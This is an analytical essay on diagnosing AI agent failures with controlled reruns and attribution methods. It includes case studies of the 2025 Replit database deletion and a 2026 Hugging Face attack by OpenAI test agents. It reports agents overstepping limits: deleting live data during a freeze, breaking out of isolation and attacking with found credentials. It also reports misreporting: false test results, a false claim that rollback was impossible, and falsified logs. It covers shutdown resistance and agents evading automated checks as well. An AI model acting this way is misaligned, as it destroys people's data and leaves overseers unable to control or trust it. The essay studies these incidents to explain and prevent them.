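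*Repair or Resample?* measured the same effect on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. Rerunning the task up to three times without any guidance repaired 6.90 percent of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29 percent, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73 percent. Without the plain reruns for comparison, both methods might have seemed mildly useful. Chance also turned successes into failures. Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns with the same settings.

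A placebo should be applied in the same way as the real change. If the investigator replaces an action, the placebo is to execute the agent's original action with the same software. If she adds a warning to the instructions, a good placebo is an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

### What an investigator can change

| Change | Example in the invented deletion | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
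| An action | The agent looks up what the credential can reach instead of deleting | Would a check at this point have saved the data? |
| A tool result | The list of databases labels one of them "production" | Would the agent have heeded a clear label? |
| The history shown to the agent | Its guess about the credential disappears from the text | Did it delete the database because it had read its own guess? |
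| The model | Another model takes over before the delete command | Would a different model have done the same? |
| The instructions | The request says "ask before deleting anything" | Would a clearer request have helped? |
| The permissions | The credential opens only the test database | Would the data have survived whatever the agent decided? |

The agent has to continue live after the change. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does this with agents that answer questions by searching for documents. It replaces a document partway through a run and lets the agent carry on from the next search. Editing the document in a finished log would not show whether the agent would have repeated the false information or recovered from it. In the harder tests, the replacement document still looks relevant and differs only in its facts.

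The result also depends on what the investigator puts in place of the original action. *AgenTracer* (2025) replaces actions with guidance from an "oracle", a source of correct answers, to find the step where a correct action would have led to success. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* can also redraw an action from the same model, to test whether the agent was likely to choose differently. The two tests can give opposite results for the same step. If the agent always trusts a credential it has found, redrawing that decision will never save the database, although a correct decision would have.

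After a change, the original run and the rerun soon stop being comparable step by step. In an experiment with web agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the model again. By the next step, the two runs made the same choice in only 28 percent of cases and were already on quite different web pages. An investigator can still compare how the runs end, but she learns little by comparing step 12 of one with step 12 of the other.

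Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, avoid this problem by testing a single decision. They edit only the text that the model sees at that point, sample its next action several times with and without the edit, and stop there. This takes much less compute than running the whole task, and chance events later in the run can't affect the result. The method could test whether a label stops the delete command, but not whether an agent that holds back at first would delete the database ten steps later.

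An investigator testing the effect of a new instruction usually has to add it at the start of the run. Suppose the investigator restores the state just before the delete command and adds a rule against reading unrelated files. The agent would see a history in which it had already broken the rule, and might become unusually careful or conclude that the rule doesn't matter. Neither reaction would show how the agent would have behaved if it had known the rule from the start.

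### Changing the history but not the world

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to change the history that an agent reads:

- A healed history corrects the agent's earlier errors, or replaces its history with a correct one.
- A provenance swap leaves the words alone but attributes them to someone else, such as the user instead of the agent.
- A placebo history has the same length as the original but harmless or idealized content.
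- A counterfactual injection adds an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Earlier experiments have made similar changes. In one, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. In another, language models played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. One model cooperated 6.9 percent of the time with its real history and 97.4 percent when the researchers replaced most of that history with invented cooperative rounds.

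Editing an agent's error out of its history is misleading if the error also changed the system the agent was working on. Suppose an agent deletes a production database instead of a test database, then tells the developer that the repair succeeded. To find out whether it would have reported honestly without the earlier mistake, an investigator edits the history to show that it deleted the test database as intended. But the production database is still missing from the system restored for the replay. The agent discovers a loss that nothing in its history explains, and may report a break-in or a hardware fault. No real run could have produced this situation, so the investigator can't use the agent's reaction to answer her question.

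If she wants to measure the full effect of the mistake, she has to restart from before it happened, or repair both the history and the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that changing only the history is useful for measuring the effect of what the agent reads, given the current state of the world. But that state can matter a great deal. They cite a test in which coding agents worked on a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when the researchers reset the project to a correct version before each one, and 36.5 percent when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

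Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would compare eight versions of an agent's history from the same restored state, but they haven't run it.

### Why early steps look causal

A simple way to test a step is to let the agent take it again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah keeps everything before the step as it was, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions, he compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome.

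Redrawing one step causes a problem because it also redraws every later one. Suppose an agent restates its task, decides whether to use a credential it has found, and then sends the delete command. It decides to use the credential 30 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the deletion follows.

| Redraw from | Reruns that end in a deletion | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restating the task | 30% | 70 points |
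| Deciding to use the credential | 30% | 70 points |
| Sending the delete command | 100% | 0 points |

Restating the task seems to matter as much as the decision, but it contributed nothing. Its row shows 70 points only because the agent also makes the decision again in those reruns. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has an interval excluding zero. Here that is the decision to use the credential, which he would call the point of commitment.

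The step this rule identifies can depend on how many reruns the investigator does. Suppose the agent checks the database's name and stops in 2 percent of reruns from the delete command. If the investigator does 20 reruns, there is about a two in three chance that all of them end in a deletion, and the investigator would then pick the decision to use the credential. In 1,000 reruns, the agent would stop about 20 times, and the investigator would pick the delete command instead. A report should therefore give the size of the effect at each step as well as the step picked under the rule.

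We can also use the table to isolate the effect of one step. Keeping the original decision and redrawing only what follows raises the deletion rate from 30 to 100 percent, while keeping the original restatement leaves it at 30 percent. We can correctly attribute the full 70-point increase to the decision by comparing these rates.

Shah's rule may also pick a different step from the decisive one, because it picks the last point at which a second try might still have saved the run rather than the earliest. The two can be many steps apart in an incident with several chances to recover.

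### Splitting credit between steps

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database might lose data only if it has also failed to make a backup. Correcting either mistake alone prevents the whole loss, so each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the loss.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the effect instead. Let v(S) be the rate of bad outcomes when the steps in the set S keep their original actions and the agent redraws all the others. We put the steps in some order and fix them one at a time. Each step gets the amount by which fixing it raises v. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

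φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where S is the set of steps that come before i in the order

Shah tested this on an artificial model with two steps that must both go wrong to cause a failure and a third that is irrelevant. His figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one at its faulty outcome raises the rate to 0.30, and holding both raises it to 1. The step held first therefore adds 0.21 and the other adds 0.70. Averaged over both orders, each step contributes 0.455, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.91.

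Shah's program had to estimate these values from samples. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0, with a sum of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would have credited the earlier step with 0.91 and the later one with 0.70, for a much larger sum of 1.61.

The test shows that the program calculates the Shapley value correctly. Shah validated his methods only on synthetic models like this one, where it makes sense to hold any step fixed while redrawing the others. In a real run, the program might have to hold the delete command fixed while redrawing the search that found the credential. If the new search finds nothing, the agent would send a command with a credential it has never seen.

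The method also takes a lot of computation. A run with 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of fixed steps, so Shah samples random orders, and each order needs many reruns. I would use it for two or three suspected steps rather than a whole log.

### How well models find a repair

Canale and Soulis used placebo reruns to score 13 language models as investigators. Each model read the complete log of a failed run in their simulated online shop and named one step and one replacement action. The score is the agent's success rate over five continuations with the replacement, minus its success rate over five placebo reruns with its original action. The software discarded or shortened free text in the replacement action to stop models from passing advice to the agent.

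The 62 failures were systematic, meaning that each time the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and then succeeded in at most one of five placebo reruns.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points above the placebo (95 percent interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points above it. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4, which would have put it fourth.

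Always naming the last step did badly here, although it does well against some sets of human labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

For 5 of the 62 failures, no model made a repair in any continuation. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't undo. Their other results fit this explanation. When the final check found three or more kinds of error, the average repair was 13.4 points, compared with 73.5 points when the agent had only left out a refund and an email or part of one.

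The average scores matter less to someone investigating a single incident than how far she can trust one diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice. It chose the same step 74 percent of the time, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. An investigator should therefore collect several diagnoses and test each one.

Systematic failures also suit this method unusually well. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more of them from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. They found only three in 210 first attempts, and the agent then succeeded in at least 60 percent of the placebo reruns of each. A deletion that happens once in 500 runs is the kind of event that people investigate, but it would never have entered the collection.

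### Why a repair may miss the cause

A successful repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that step, but the mistake may have happened somewhere else. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could correcting the refund at step 40.

One of their real cases is similar. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and only its email failed the check. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund amount at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although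 three of five had succeeded with the original amount.

A repair can also limit the harm without removing its cause. If the agent in the invented deletion had first copied every database, the company could have restored its data. This would be a good reason to require backups, but it wouldn't explain why the agent mistook the production database for the test one.

Sometimes a rerun passes without solving the problem. One task in *Repair or Resample?* asked how often Chicago had snow on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents couldn't find the weather records. In a plain rerun, they correctly answered 30 percent but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns. The automatic check counted this as a repair.

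Several other methods treat a successful rerun as evidence for a diagnosis, with different safeguards. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide a log wherever the agents made a new plan, propose a mistake for each part, and edit a plan or an instruction to correct it. The diagnosis counts as supported if the run then succeeds, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but the run still fails. The edits turned 18 percent of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another, and the reruns confirmed or rejected 30 to 60 percent of the diagnoses. Ma, Zhang and colleagues doubt that a failure always has one responsible step, because several different edits could each repair the same failure. But a successful rerun may not confirm the diagnosis, since a new plan may contain better ideas as well as a correction, and a run can recover by chance.

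*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if any one of three replacements turns failure into success. Trying three replacements makes a lucky success more likely. If a run would recover by chance 20 percent of the time, at least one of three useless replacements would succeed 49 percent of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 42.7 percent of 1,299 failures, but they executed the changed runs only for programming tasks. For the other three kinds of task, a model predicted, perhaps accurately, what a rerun would have produced.

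REFLECT, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, includes placebo controls. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and lets the agent continue. It also tries the repair at the wrong step to test whether the location matters. But the real repairs ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so the temperature could account for part of any difference between their results.

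*Repair or Resample?* similarly compares interventions at different steps. A single intervention repaired 20.15 percent of failures with its targeted method and 3.73 percent at a random step. The targeted method also told the agent what seemed to be wrong, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from finding the right step.

Testing more than one step helps an investigator tell whether a change that prevents a failure also corrects its cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. If making it read the policy prevents the wrong refund, and correcting only step 40 also works, the investigator has good evidence of how the failure developed. She can report that the agent skipped the policy and that the wrong refund could still have been prevented at step 40.

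### Testing motives: the dispute about shutdown

Reruns can also test explanations of an agent's motives, if the explanations predict different results. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some language models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving simple math problems on a computer when they received a notice that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some disabled the shutdown script and kept working, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

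In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation for why models resisted shutdown in Palisade's environment. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which was more important. In its reasoning text, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the problems as its main goal. Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the environment and changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority. Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied when shutting down was itself the task.

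This is strong evidence that the ambiguity was necessary for the resistance in those tests. It counts against a strong drive for self-preservation, because one sentence about priorities should not have removed such a drive. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear order would override.

Palisade replied with a longer paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which covered more models and many more versions of the prompt. Clearer and more emphatic instructions affected the resistance, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found, but didn't always end it. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, in some cases up to 97 percent of the time. Resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. To the researchers' surprise, the models obeyed the instruction less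 often when it was in the system prompt than in the user prompt.

Ambiguity therefore can't explain every case. But a model might disobey a clear instruction either to preserve itself or because training made it too eager to finish its tasks. To tell these motives apart, an investigator could let the model finish all the problems before the shutdown notice arrives. Of the two motives, only self-preservation would then give it a reason to resist.

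## Competing accounts of the 2025 Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database on Replit, a service on which people build apps by describing them in words. The app belonged to Jason Lemkin, a tech investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. People have since blamed the agent, the platform, the underlying model and Lemkin. Replit could have tested these explanations by rerunning the agent. Outsiders have to rely mainly on Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's messages, and Replit's replies.

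### The events of July 2025

Bruce Gil reports in Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin started posting about the project on 11 July and wanted a working app within 30 days. By day four, the agent was overwriting the app on its own and adding people who didn't exist, but Lemkin carried on. He ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

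LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts from 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted his production database at the end of the previous day. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that he noticed something was wrong when a batch job failed, and that he pressed the agent for a reason. The agent answered that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier saved state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

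Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July. He confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, called this unacceptable, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. By 22 July Lemkin was using Replit again.

Some of these facts are better supported than others. In the table, "documented" means that Replit, which had the records, confirmed the fact or published it about its own product.

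| Fact | Standing | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit apps used one database for both development and live data | Documented | Replit's announcement of separate databases |
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Documented | Masad's post |
| A freeze was in force, and a project file required permission for every change | Claimed by the user | Lemkin's posts; the agent agreed when he asked |
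| The database looked empty before the agent acted | Claimed by the agent | Its later explanation |
| The command `npm run db:push` destroyed the data | Claimed by the agent | Its later explanation |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | Claimed by the agent | Its later explanation, which has "1,196+" |
| The agent reported that tests had passed when they had not | Claimed by the user | Lemkin's posts |
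| The agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people | Claimed by the user | Lemkin's video on LinkedIn |
| Rollback was impossible | Claimed by the agent, and false | The rollback worked |
| Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work | Claimed by the user | His own estimate |

Press reports usually state the number of lost records as fact, although it comes from the agent's own list of what it did wrong. The number may well be right, since the agent could have counted the records earlier in the project. Replit could check it against a backup.

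Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) credits Lemkin, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both may be right, if Lemkin started the recovery and it relied on copies Replit had stored.

### The 4,000 invented people

Many reports conflate the deleted records with the invented ones. The Leo's Lightbulbs newsletter *Oopsie, Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data* says the agent invented about 4,000 user accounts to hide the deletion. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also describes the fabricated data as a cover-up of the error.

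The order of events doesn't support this. Gil puts the first invented people on day four, several days before the deletion, so the agent can't have added them to hide it. None of these reports gives a date for the 4,000 records, but The Register treats them as a separate error. It also quotes Lemkin's remark that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this" directly after mentioning the fictional people. Leo's Lightbulbs turned the remark into eleven orders to leave production alone.

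Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion, but the example he gave of this was the false test results. An analyst should therefore record at least two problems, the deletion and the repeated making up of data, which may have different causes. Separate development and live databases would have protected the live records, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent from filling the development database with fictional people.

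### An agent that ignored a freeze

Lemkin's explanation was that the agent "went rogue". His best evidence is that it ignored code freezes repeatedly. He had complained about this before the deletion, and on 20 July, by The Register's dating, he wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. Masad didn't dispute the complaint and wrote that Replit had heard the "code freeze" pain "loud and clear". Several violations in a few days suggest that written instructions had only a weak effect on this agent, whereas a single violation could have been a rare accident.

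If the agent's command destroyed the data, this account passes the but-for test, because an agent that respected the freeze would not have run the command. But it doesn't explain why the agent ran it. The only public evidence of "panic" is what the agent wrote afterwards, and such explanations are weak evidence of an agent's reasons. Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the agent's answers. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?"

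The confession may have come from a different model than the one that deleted the database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 by the time of the confession, but doesn't make clear whether he switched before or after the deletion.

The agent also claimed to have seen an empty database before it ran the command that supposedly emptied it, a discrepancy that most of the coverage didn't mention. In apps built with Drizzle, a common database toolkit, `npm run db:push` compares the project's written description of the database structure with the live database and applies the differences directly, as CareNova's *Migrations (push vs migrate)* explains for another app. If Lemkin's app used Drizzle, which is likely but not documented, the command could have destroyed records by removing a table that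 was no longer in the description. It would not normally delete the contents of unchanged tables.

The records may still have been there, and the agent's query failed or looked in the wrong place. In that case, the command deleted them, and the agent's disobedience was a but-for cause of the loss. Alternatively, some earlier step may have already removed the records, and the command only rebuilt empty tables. In that case, the agent still broke the freeze, but the data would have been gone even if it had stopped and asked.

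Replit could have decided between these possibilities without running the agent again. It would have needed the agent's last query before the command, its result, and a list of the changes the command made. It could also have restored the database to its state one second before the command and counted the records.

Testing the motive would require reruns. Replit could rerun the agent from just before the command, with the query's result changed to show the records, and compare how often it runs the command with how often it does so in placebo reruns. A large drop would mean that the empty result prompted the command, which is the only part of the "panic" explanation that anyone could confirm. Replit could test two further explanations for the disobedience by repeating the freeze instruction in the latest message or by replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.

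### A platform with one database

Masad described the incident as a failure of the platform. An agent working in development had reached production data, which he wrote "should never be possible". This account has the strongest evidence of all, because Replit later admitted that its apps had until then used a single database for development and for live customer data. The admission is in a Replit announcement, the opening of which PulseAugur carries.

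The but-for test is also easier to apply here. If the agent's tools could have reached only a development copy, the same command would have damaged only that copy. An engineer could confirm this by running the recorded command in a project with two databases.

However, the new arrangement might not have protected Lemkin's records. According to heise online, he described the project as a demo app that held real data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* calls "production" a rather grand term for a pet project. When a platform has two databases, someone building an app works mostly in the development one, and Replit now creates the production database when the user publishes the app. If Lemkin had loaded his real contacts into the development database and had not yet published, the agent could still have deleted them.

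Replit's deployment records would show whether the app was live. If it was, and the contacts were part of the live service, separate development and production databases would almost certainly have protected the contacts. If the app wasn't live, Masad's explanation is weaker, and the relevant protection was a backup.

### What "hallucination" can explain

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Leo's Lightbulbs reports that a Replit spokesperson blamed hallucinations. In SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), this explanation concerns the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible. The agent made that claim after the deletion, so the claim can't have caused the deletion.

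It may have caused a different harm, the time that Lemkin spent believing his data was gone. The AI Incident Database records that the claim delayed recovery. The delay was probably short, since LatestLY's copies of his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback both carry the date 18 July. (The Register dates the second post a day later, perhaps because of time zones.)

Masad gave a more specific reason for the false claim, saying that the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. This is plausible, because Replit had begun saving the database along with the code only in May 2025, as Neon, its database supplier, explained at the time. A model trained earlier couldn't have learned about the feature in training. But the information was available to people. The Stack quotes a Replit quick-start guide that described a rollback as covering "any database changes".

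This is one of the few claims in the case that Replit could easily settle by rerunning the agent. It could restore the conversation as it stood after the deletion and ask the agent the same question many times, with and without the relevant page of documentation. If the agent rarely gave the false answer with the page but often gave it without, the missing documentation was probably responsible.

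People who blame the deletion itself on model error have to point to a different mistake, the agent's belief that the database was empty. The model made an error if its query returned a list of records and it still described the database as empty. If the query returned an empty result, the model read it correctly, although it should have checked further before changing anything. The fault behind the empty result would then lie in the query, the tool or the data.

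### A written instruction treated as a lock

Some critics held Lemkin responsible. The Stack suggested that he had not read the manual and had trusted a model's output without question. He also knew before the deletion that the agent ignored freezes, since he wrote in his post announcing the loss that it did so "constantly".

Many software companies enforce a code freeze by withdrawing permission to change the code. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, some of them in a project file called replit.md. The instructions in that file were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent could read them, but nothing in the scaffold prevented it from violating them. Lemkin reached the same conclusion on 20 July, when he wrote that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce a code freeze.

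To apply the but-for test, we have to decide what he would have done if he had understood this. If he had left the agent alone until Replit offered a real lock, the deletion would presumably not have happened. If he had exported his contacts every evening, the deletion would still have happened but would have done him much less harm. He might instead have looked for a lock, found none, and carried on as before.

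Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't tell what he asked the agent to do during the freeze. The log entry to look for is his last message before the deletion command. If he asked the agent to repair something, he was relying on it to respect the freeze while it worked. If he only asked a question, the case against him is weaker, and weaker still if he sent nothing. The time of the command matters too, because in his first angry post he raised the possibility that Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now".

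Even if Lemkin's reliance on the instruction was a but-for cause, it isn't a strong reason to blame him. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a customer with "0 coding skills". People like that customer can hardly be expected to know that an agent may acknowledge a rule and then break it. Lemkin's mistake was foreseeable, and Replit was in a much better position than its customers to guard against it.

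His later comments also suggest that he had trusted the agent's account of the incident too much. He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claims about the deletion.

### Which accounts can be true together

Suppose the agent's version of events is correct and the app was live. The database would have survived if the agent had obeyed the freeze, if the platform had kept live data out of its reach, if the query had shown the records, or if Lemkin had stopped using the agent until he had a real lock. All four factors pass the but-for test, so Lemkin and Masad can both be right about the cause. The reruns described above could show how much each factor raised the chance of a deletion, but they couldn't show that only one was the real cause.

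The accounts compete only where they depend on different facts. If an earlier step had already emptied the database, the agent's decision to run the command does not explain the loss, but the shared database still might, because the earlier step probably reached the live data in the same way. If Lemkin had never published the app, the shared database explains less of the loss and the agent's behavior explains more.

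The public evidence best supports the shared database as a contributing factor. The agent's disobedience is the next best supported, because Lemkin reported it several times and Replit didn't deny it. The evidence for the agent's stated motive is poor. The "hallucination" about rollback is well supported but irrelevant to the deletion. This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence for each factor, so a weakly supported one could still have mattered a great deal.

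### What Replit changed

Masad announced several remedies within days. Replit had begun to separate development and production databases over the weekend, starting with a beta for new apps. It would improve rollbacks and make the agent search Replit's documentation. It was also working on a planning and chat mode in which the agent doesn't change the code, and later released this as Plan Mode.

Replit could change the databases, the modes and the documents that the agent read. It couldn't retrain the agent's models to respect a freeze, because they came from Anthropic, and it couldn't make its customers more cautious. Separate databases would have been a sensible precaution even if the log had shown that the agent misread a query or that Lemkin had asked for the change himself. The choice of remedy is therefore poor evidence about the cause, although Masad's accompanying admission is good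 evidence.

Even with this separation, an agent that removes the wrong table in development could still cause a loss of live data, though only if a person then publishes the app. On publishing, Replit applies any structural changes made with the agent to the production database, including deleted tables and columns, according to its *Development and production*.

Rollback has also changed. According to Replit's current documentation, an ordinary rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses otherwise, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. An agent that told a customer today that an ordinary rollback wouldn't restore production data would be right, so rerunning the 2025 conversation with today's documentation would test a different question.

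### The promised postmortem

Masad wrote that the postmortem would "determine exactly what happened", but Replit appears never to have published it. The nearest thing is Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a post of about 590 words that presents the checkpoints, the separate databases and the agent's better use of documentation. These remedies don't establish what the agent saw before it ran the command.

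Fast Company published an interview headlined "Replit CEO: What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". A Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* (2025), quotes its opening, which describes the incident as "not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that vibe coders may misunderstand what agents can do. This places more responsibility on the user than Masad's own post did. The opening adds that Lemkin came back to the project and found the records gone, which fits his first suspicion that the deletion happened between sessions. The opening doesn't mention the query or the command.

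Replit was unusually well placed to find out more because its checkpoints saved the code, the database and the agent's memory together. Its engineers could have restored an earlier state and replayed the run up to the command. Neon typically kept a database's history for up to seven days, so unless somebody saved a copy, the state before the deletion would have expired around 24 July.

According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a rollback also reversed the "AI conversation context". Lemkin may therefore have erased the agent's record of the deletion when he rolled his project back. The remaining evidence would then be his screenshots and any logs Replit kept internally.

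## Two investigations of the 2026 Hugging Face attack

A year after the Replit deletion, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time outside researchers could read the agents' logs, including their reasoning text.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without free access to the internet. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some reached the internet through it. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had exposed online. Over the next three days, about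 700 agents took part in an attack that reached Hugging Face's production systems and private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI realized a week later that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Who investigated, and what they could read

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the investigators found and how OpenAI's terms limited their work. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and dangers of AI models, and one works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

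| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | Its own staff, with advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Three researchers, on site for six days over three visits |
| Material | Its own systems, the agents' runs and the models' training runs | About 1,300 logs with full reasoning text, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
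| Dates | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely from 7 July |
| Control over the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| Analysis | OpenAI's own techniques, on millions of runs | Mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack |

OpenAI didn't pay the outside team, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, including, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behavior. The scope excluded how training had produced the behavior and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

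The outside team could trace causes only as far as the scope set in advance allowed. They could find causes in the test and in the agents' reasoning, but only OpenAI could look for them in training or in its own decisions. So the fact that the outside team didn't discuss training is not evidence that it mattered less.

### Gaps in a very large record

The outside team first received a poor sample of logs, about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the agents' board. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, but the researchers could match only three of these to agents in their logs. OpenAI matched six after a more thorough search.

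For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. They estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their logs, which an earlier search had missed.

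Even this fuller collection contains only agents that used the board. The great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never did. OpenAI could compare the two groups, which might show how they differed, but the outside team couldn't.

The logs also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to reconstruct the main phases of the attack, but not always to establish which of two agents acted first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method spread to the others did, but the estimated times could be wrong.

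Many logs ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, and an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of logs. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

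Wijk and colleagues used Sol to search for deception, but about 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. They noticed no case in which Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one. This matters most for their finding that agents tried to fool automated checks but only rarely thought about hiding from people. That finding rests on Sol's search, and a search biased in the agents' favor would have produced the same result.

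Despite all this material, it remains unknown why many of the agents stopped and what they would have done if they had continued. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including every important coordinator of the attack that the researchers had identified. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they didn't establish which.

### The causes each team names

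OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. It also found that training had rewarded cheating. The outside team's explanation overlaps with this one but differs on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

| Factor | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Main evidence |
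| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded cheating in training | Contributed | Out of scope | Examples from training, and a rising rate |
| Impossible tasks | Contributed | Contributed | The tasks that agents discussed; reasoning text |
| Persistence | Contributed | Long runs made large joint projects possible | Agents with larger budgets used the board more |
| Messages between agents | Contributed | Contributed | Order of events; reasoning text |
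| Aim of the attack | To find solutions | Mainly to understand the scorer | Reasoning text |

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The scorer is the software that decides whether an agent has passed. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal them.

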